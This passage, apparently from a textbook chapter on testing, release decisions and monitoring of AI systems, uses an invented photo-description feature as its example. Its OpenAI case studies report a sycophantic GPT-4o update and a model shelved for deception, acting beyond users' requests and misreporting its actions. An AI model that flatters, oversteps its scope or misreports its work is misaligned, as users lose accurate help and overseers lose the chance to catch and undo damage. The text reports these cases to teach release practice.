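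The survey measured agreement with the requirements, not their effectiveness. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether audits that meet these requirements find more failures or prevent more harm. Respondents could also endorse every requirement without having to fund any of them. Asking people to divide a fixed budget among the requirements would reveal more about their priorities. With 128 respondents, each percentage has a margin of error of about six to eight points, so most of the ranking could be noise.

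The respondents were also not experienced auditors. The researchers invited 1,720 people they found through GitHub and LinkedIn, and 8.3% replied. About 40% of the final sample had less than a year's experience assessing robustness, and 57% were aged 18 to 24.

The written comments are more useful than the ratings. One respondent warned against "over-burdening low risk systems", and another against human reviewers "rubber-stamping" results. Two raised the problem of parts supplied by other companies, which the original list had missed, so the researchers added a 44th requirement. Several said that a fix should not count as evidence of robustness until someone has tested it.

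### Inside the team or outside it

An analyst on the product team hears about changes early, knows where the model is weak, and can get a problem fixed before anyone else notices it. But the analyst's manager wants to ship, and the analyst may have helped choose the fix. An outside reviewer has less to lose by reporting bad news, but usually arrives late and has to rely on the team for data and explanations.

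Banks have long dealt with this problem, because they use models to set prices, approve loans and estimate losses. US regulators' 2011 guidance on model risk called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. It said the people who validate a model should generally not be the ones who built or use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. Developers could do some of the testing if someone independent reviewed it. The guidance also said challengers need incentives, competence and influence, so putting them in a separate department is not enough.

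In 2012, a trading unit at JPMorgan Chase introduced a new model that roughly halved its reported risk, and the bank's separate model review group approved it. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and it contained a calculation error. The bank's investigation found that the reviewers had relied too much on the trading unit's test results and had been under some pressure to approve the model quickly. The unit lost about $6 billion that year, mostly because of its trades, but the model had made those trades look safer than they were.

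Outside auditors can have conflicts of interest too. Deng and colleagues point out that an evaluation is not truly independent when a company pays for it and sets its terms. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore want audits to disclose who chose and paid the auditor, and whether the auditor ever worked on the system.

The photo team could split the testing between its own analyst, who would test from the start and help fix problems, and a reviewer who reports to a different manager. The reviewer would approve the criteria, keep the final test photos hidden from the team and run the last test. This would add perhaps a week or two to each release, which seems reasonable for a feature that might name medicines.

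### Twitter stops cropping

Twitter used to crop large photos in its feed around the point where an algorithm predicted people would look first. In September 2020, users posted examples in which the algorithm kept a white face and cut out a Black one. Twitter said it had tested for bias before launch and found none.

Twitter then had three of its own researchers examine the algorithm. They joined photos of celebrities from different groups into single images and recorded which face the algorithm favoured. Parity would mean favouring each group equally often. The company published the results in May 2021.

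| Groups compared | Difference from parity | Favoured group |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 8% | Women |
| Black and white people | 4% | White people |
| Black and white women | 7% | White women |
| Black and white men | 2% | White men |

These gaps are smaller than the viral examples might suggest. With a limit of 5%, the algorithm would have passed on race overall and failed for women, so the result would have depended on which comparisons the team chose. Twitter based its decision on user choice rather than on a limit. It concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures, and began to show photos of ordinary shapes in full on phones. The researchers argued that even an algorithm with no gaps would take that choice away.

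Dropping automatic cropping also protected users from failures that the audit had not covered. When Twitter invited outsiders to test the algorithm that summer, the winning entry showed that it favored faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Users lost almost nothing when automatic cropping ended, which made the decision easy in one respect. Blind users would lose far more if the photo feature were withdrawn, so its team can't avoid setting limits by dropping it.

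### OpenAI releases a flatterer

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

In an account published that May, OpenAI said that its standard evaluations had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against favourable results. It chose to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

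The test results were favourable partly because the model was sycophantic. People tend to like being agreed with, so testing which version they prefer can reward flattery. Training had the same problem, because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this reward had weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to let behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch even when the evidence was only qualitative. That rule is useful for any team. If a blind tester says the photo feature's descriptions have started to sound too certain, the team should find out why before release, even without a measured error rate. The team could give the analyst a fixed period, such as a week, to turn the worry into a test, so that vague unease doesn't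 block every release.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, OpenAI made the opposite choice, confirming on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports two reasons from Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems: the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and it would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported the actions it had taken.

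Overstepping and misreporting are worse in combination, because people may lose the chance to undo damage that an accurate report would have revealed.

When nobody knows what rate of deception is acceptable, a practical criterion is that a new model deceive users no more often than its predecessor. This at least keeps the rate from rising, but the rate may already have been too high. Wider use can also increase the number of deceptions. If the new model deceives users in the same share of tasks but people give it ten times as many tasks, there will be ten times as many deceptions. A company should therefore also set an absolute limit on deception.

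By the time a developer decides whether to release a model like this to customers, its staff may already be using it to write code with access to internal systems. For the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate precautions for each stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment for public release.

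*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one making it. The GPT-4o release a year and a half earlier supports this argument, because OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts and, as with Astra 6.1, the choice was its own. A regulator would have trouble replacing the company's tests, since OpenAI knows its models best and found these problems itself. But a regulator could set the limit and check the evidence, so that less would depend on the company's judgment at the time.

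### What law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to such a limit. Article 15 requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to be consistently accurate, robust and secure against attack to an "appropriate" level. The Act gives no numerical threshold for "appropriate", so companies still have to set and defend their own criteria. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Owotogbe and colleagues note that a provider who breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

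These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. The photo feature would probably not count as high-risk, but that could change if the company marketed it as a medical device for identifying medicines.

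In the United States, the best-known general standard is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It recommends that organisations document how far their test results apply beyond the conditions they tested, involve assessors who did not build the system, and decide explicitly whether to deploy it. The photo feature's report would cover much of this. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which would leave these testing steps largely unaffected.

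US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance in April 2026. The new version keeps the idea of effective challenge but gives banks more freedom to match the effort to the risk. It is not binding. It also excludes generative AI, so a bank can find detailed advice on validating a model that scores loan applications, but not a chatbot that explains the decision to the applicant.

Deng and colleagues found that even the expectation of regulation leads companies to hire staff and write policies. They also warn of "symbolic compliance", where a company sets up committees and fills in documents that change nothing about its products. Regulators could check for this by asking a company for its last ten release reports and counting how many led it to delay, restrict or cancel a release.

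## Monitoring after release

A team decides to release a product based on data from before launch, but the conditions of use keep changing afterwards. Nights get longer, phone makers change their cameras, and people find new things to photograph. Drift is distribution shift that develops after release. Monitoring means watching for drift and for the errors it may cause. The main difficulty is delay, since the quickest signals reveal little about errors and the team has to wait for the ones that measure them.

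### What a team can watch

| Signal | Typical delay for the photo feature (invented) | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input statistics, such as brightness and language | Hours | Whether the descriptions are right |
| The model's confidence | Hours | Mistakes made with high confidence |
| User behaviour, such as retaking a photo | Days | Errors that users don't notice |
| Complaints | Weeks | Errors that users don't notice or don't bother to report |
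| A labelled sample | Weeks | Rare failures |

Input statistics are easy to collect because software can compute them without anyone looking at a photo. They also reveal broken data. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 engineers who keep models running at different companies. One described noticing that data meant to cover 50 US states contained only 40.

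Complaints are harder to interpret than they look. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents mixes how much people use a system, how often it does harm and how readily people report it. For the photo feature:

complaints = photos × error rate × share of errors reported

Suppose users take a million photos a month, the feature gets 7.35% of them wrong, and users report one error in 500. These figures are invented, as are all the feature's figures below. The team would get 147 complaints a month. If the error rate rose to 10%, the team would get 200. If a newspaper article instead made users twice as likely to report an error, the team would get 294, although the feature had not changed. Dividing complaints by the number of photos corrects for growing use, but not for the article.

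A team can measure the error rate directly only with labels, which often come late. One engineer in the 2024 study said feedback on live predictions took at least two weeks and sometimes never came. Another engineer's company hired freelancers to label about 20 examples a day. The photo team would need raters to check photos from users who have agreed to share them.

### Testing for drift

A two-sample test estimates whether two sets of data could have come from the same source. In a 2025 survey of practitioners, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, list the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test among the methods in use. For brightness, it works like this:

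1. Take 1,000 photos from just after release and 1,000 from this week.
2. For each level of brightness, work out what share of each sample is darker than that level.
3. Find the level where the two shares differ most. This largest difference is *D*.
4. Report drift if *D* is greater than 1.36 × √((*n* + *m*) / (*n* × *m*)), where *n* and *m* are the sample sizes.

The 1.36 corresponds to the 5% significance level. With 1,000 photos in each sample, the limit is 0.061. If 30% of photos were dim at release and 38% are dim now, *D* is at least 0.08, which is above the limit and counts as drift.

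A detected change may still be too small to matter. With 100,000 photos in each sample, the limit falls to 0.006, and a rise in dim photos from 30% to 31% is enough to trigger the test. The retrained model has error rates of 4.5% for bright photos and 14% for dim ones, so that rise would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the overall error rate. The team could instead set its limit by the effect on errors. The share of dim photos would have to rise by about 10.5 percentage points to add one point to the overall error rate.

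Drift can even be a sign of improvement. If the spoken prompt persuades more people to turn on a light, the photos get brighter and the test detects drift while errors fall. Other changes are cyclical. For *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022) interviewed 13 practitioners. One had worked on an app that people used most at weekends and wondered how a monitoring system would distinguish such a cycle from a real problem. Comparing each Saturday with earlier Saturdays would help, but comparing one winter with the last requires a year of data.

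Errors can also rise without any detectable change in the inputs. A faulty update to the speech software can spoil the descriptions while the photos stay the same. The right answer for a given photo can also change, which is called concept shift. A team that tests each property separately can miss a change in how the properties combine. If photos of German text get darker while photos of English text get brighter, the overall mix of brightness levels and languages may stay the same, even if the model now sees more dim German text and finds that combination hardest. Some tests, such as maximum mean discrepancy, compare many properties at once, but Shergadwala and colleagues note that these tests need a lot of tuning.

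### How long an alarm takes

Suppose the spoken prompt has changed few people's habits, so the repaired feature still gets 7.35% of photos wrong in use. Each week, raters label 500 random photos, no more than one per user. The measured rate will vary by chance, so the team sets the alarm three standard errors above the usual rate:

limit = *p* + 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 7.35% + 3 × 1.17% ≈ 10.9%

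Suppose the true error rate rises to 10%. That is still below the limit, so the alarm sounds only in weeks when the sample happens to contain enough extra errors to cross it. This happens in about 26% of weeks, so the average wait for an alarm is 1/0.26, or nearly four weeks. There is about a 30% chance that four weeks will pass without one. During an average wait, users get about 23,000 more wrong descriptions than they would have at the old rate. If the labels take two weeks to arrive, the team learns of the problem two weeks later. A rise to 20% would almost certainly trigger the alarm with the first full week's sample.

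The team can shorten the wait by accepting more false alarms or paying for more labels.

| Alarm | Chance of catching a rise to 10% in a given week | Average wait | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard errors, 500 photos a week | 26% | 3.8 weeks | About one a decade |
| Two standard errors, 500 photos a week | 59% | 1.7 weeks | Slightly more than one a year |
| Three standard errors, 2,000 photos a week | 91% | 1.1 weeks | About one a decade |

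For a single alarm, a limit of two standard errors is better because one or two needless investigations a year do less harm than weeks of undetected errors. The team could also add up the last four weeks of labels and test the total. Four weeks after the rise, the total would have a 91% chance of exceeding its three-standard-error limit, compared with about a 70% chance that at least one of four weekly alarms would have sounded.

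### Watching groups separately

Alarms for individual groups take longer to trigger because each group has only part of the sample. Suppose every group starts with an error rate of 7.35%, and the rate in one group then rises to 10%.

| Photos of the group labelled each week | Alarm limit | Chance of an alarm in a given week | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10.9% | 26% | 4 weeks |
| 100 | 15.2% | 4% | 25 weeks |
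| 50 | 18.4% | 2.4% | 41 weeks |

If the 500 photos were split equally between five languages, the team would wait nearly six months on average to learn that the feature had got this much worse for German text. If a group supplied one photo in ten, the average wait would be more than nine months.

Separate alarms are still worthwhile because they can catch a large failure in one group much sooner than the overall alarm. If the error rate on German text doubled to 14.7%, the overall rate would rise only to 8.8%. The overall alarm would take about 18 weeks on average to detect the change, while the German alarm would take two or three. To speed up the alarm for a small group, the team can label disproportionately many of that group's photos, then reweight them when calculating the overall rate.

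This works for languages, which software can recognise, but the team doesn't know which ordinary users are blind. It could ask its panel of blind and low-vision people to keep sending photos after release. Panel members get used to the feature, though, so the team should replace some of them regularly.

### What practitioners do

Of the 91 practitioners in the survey by Naveed and colleagues, 77% said they monitored their systems. Automated monitoring was the main method for 47% of all respondents, manual checks for 19%, user feedback for 9% and a mixture for 2%. About three-quarters of those who monitored had encountered problems in live systems, compared with about half of those who did not monitor. Monitoring may reveal problems that would otherwise be missed, but people who have had problems may be more likely to start monitoring.

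Most respondents (60%) said they took two days or less to detect and fix a problem. This isn't comparable to the photo feature's alarm, which took much longer, because many of the problems they described were slow responses or overloaded servers, which are obvious at once. Respondents also couldn't include failures they had never noticed. The sample was limited too, since two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer and more than half had three years' experience or less.

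Silent failure, where a model gives a wrong answer without any error message, was the most common difficulty in a smaller survey about robustness. *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2025) reports 30 valid responses, 19 of which named it. When asked how they found out that a model was going wrong, 19 respondents mentioned user feedback and 16 mentioned monitoring tools. Respondents could choose several answers, which may partly explain why user feedback was so much more common than in the larger survey.

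Too many alerts can be as bad as too few. The photo team's five axes have 17 values in total, such as "dim" and "German". If the team checked four signals for each value every week at the 5% significance level, its 68 tests would produce about 3.4 false alarms a week, or 177 a year. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action and that "you typically ignore most alerts". At another company, new engineers found their first weeks on alert duty so confusing that new hires now start by shadowing a colleague. That company was also building a model to hide the kinds of alert that engineers had ignored. This is risky if the engineers ignored those alerts because they were tired rather than because the alerts were false.

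The engineers also struggled to choose which values should trigger an alert. One said that "no one knows how to set" them. Some teams had committed to a minimum standard, such as 95% accuracy, below which they counted the system as broken. This is essentially a robustness claim that continues after release. The photo team already claims a maximum error rate of 15% on dim photos and could base an alert on that limit.

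Teams monitor subgroups much less often than overall performance. Naveed and colleagues found that few respondents watched for unfairness, although many considered it a priority. One blamed a lack of balanced labelled data across subgroups. In the survey by Abdelkader and colleagues, 25 of the 30 respondents agreed that monitoring for bias was essential, and nine said that monitoring qualities such as fairness was one of their main difficulties. In the 2022 interviews, all 13 practitioners counted drift as part of monitoring, but only five stressed fairness, bias and model versions. One said fairness monitoring was "rare so far" and that regulation was driving it at big banks. Shankar and colleagues didn't ask about fairness, but some of the engineers they studied broke down results by customer group to look for common failures.

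Shergadwala and colleagues warn that a product can get worse for one group while its average performance stays the same. The long waits for small groups suggest that companies will have to pay for labels.

### Responding to an alarm

Suppose the photo feature's alarm sounds because raters found 57 errors in 500 photos, or 11.4%. The team should confirm the rise on new photos, since the old sample triggered the alarm partly by chance. In a sample of 1,000 new photos, the measured error rate would exceed 9.0% about 85% of the time if the true rate were 10%, but only about 2% of the time if it were still 7.35%. The team should also check whether the raters' instructions have changed, because new instructions could raise the measured rate even if the feature hasn't changed.

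Next, the team should break down the errors by phone model, language, lighting and software version. Suppose a quarter of the photos come from phones with a new camera update that compresses pictures more heavily. The feature gets 18% of those photos wrong and still gets 7.35% of the others wrong, for an overall error rate of 10.0%. The team can then stop the update from reaching more phones.

When a suspected failure could injure someone, the team should limit users' exposure before confirming it. If one credible report suggests that the nut warnings have stopped working, the team should switch them off and tell users. Waiting for 1,000 labels to confirm the failure would leave users relying on warnings that might not appear.

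Releasing a change in stages limits how many users a failure can affect at first. Several of the engineers in the 2024 study released changes to a small share of users first, then to more. For the photo feature, a 1% release would produce about 2,300 photos a week. If enough of those users agreed to share their photos, the team could still label 500, so the alarm would work as quickly as after a full release. But during the average wait for an alarm, a rise in the error rate to 10% would cause about 230 extra errors instead of 23,000. The first users should be a random sample, because volunteers may have newer phones or more patience. A staged release can't catch a failure that develops later.

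Rolling back means returning to an earlier version of a model, as OpenAI did after releasing its flattering GPT-4o update. It is usually faster than retraining. When Abdelkader and colleagues asked what to do if a model deviates from normal behaviour, 21 respondents chose retraining. Only one suggested reverting the change, which was not a listed option. Some engineers in the 2024 study kept an older or simpler model ready for this purpose.

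A rollback helps only if it reverts the change that caused the failure. In this example, the photo feature's model hasn't changed, so the team should ask for the camera update to be reversed. Going back to version 1 of the model wouldn't help, even if it handled compressed photos well, because it got 10.0% of photos wrong in ordinary use.

The team also has to notify people. Users who can't see the photos can't tell which descriptions were wrong, so the feature should tell them aloud which dates were affected and what kinds of error occurred. Legal duties to report are narrow. Mengesha and colleagues describe duties under the EU AI Act, which apply to high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, and under laws in California and New York, which cover only a few developers of the most advanced models. The photo feature's errors would probably fall outside all of these. The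 AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, but does not specify how to analyse the data.

Finally, the incident should become a permanent test. At one company in the 2024 study, three people went through a queue of failed predictions every week, and analysts collected similar data to add to the test set. The photo team could save 300 photos in both the old and new compression and test the model on them before every release. Like any challenge set, these photos should stay separate from the random sample and out of the training data.

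Quick fixes need the same attention. Engineers told Shankar and colleagues that they often added a filter or rule because retraining took too long. One said it was too risky to remove old filters even after the model had improved, because other parts of the system might fail. If a team records why it added each filter, it can test the system without that filter, as with a block list, before deciding whether to remove it.

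### Approving updates in advance

In the United States, makers of medical devices often need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a significant change, which can add to the delay in fixing a model that has begun to fail. A predetermined change control plan lets them get approval for specified future updates in advance.

In August 2026, international regulators set out the contents of such a plan in IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). The plan's three parts describe the changes, explain how the maker will test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The maker must set acceptance criteria in advance and have a way to block any update that fails them. The plan should also cover how the maker will inform users. The document is a common reference for regulators and is not binding.

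If the photo feature became a medical device for identifying medicines, its plan might look like this.

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Change | Retrain every three months with new photos of medicine packets |
| Test | 1,100 new packets each time, with the whole 95% interval for wrong names below 1% |
| If the update fails | Keep the current version and record the failure |
| Outside the plan | Advising users whether two medicines are safe to take together |

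The change in the last row would need a new application because a plan can cover only changes within the device's original intended use. Changing the plan itself will usually need authorisation too, because otherwise a maker could relax the criteria whenever an update failed them.

The regulator approves the procedure without seeing each result, so every test should use new packets. A plan covers only the changes a maker intends to make. It doesn't detect changes in the world, so the maker still has to monitor the device.

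In the United States, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve these plans in 2022, and the agency first finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 (Al-Faruque, *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*, 2024). The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and applies to all three main routes to market. It also explains when a change still needs a new application, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

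The rules for generative devices are less settled. In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper seeking comment on how makers should monitor such products after release. The paper, the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The comment period closed on October 19, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 responses. Many of these devices will run on another company's general-purpose model, and Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* notes that makers may have to monitor that model as well as their own. This is difficult because a maker may learn that a supplier has updated its model only when the device's error rate changes.
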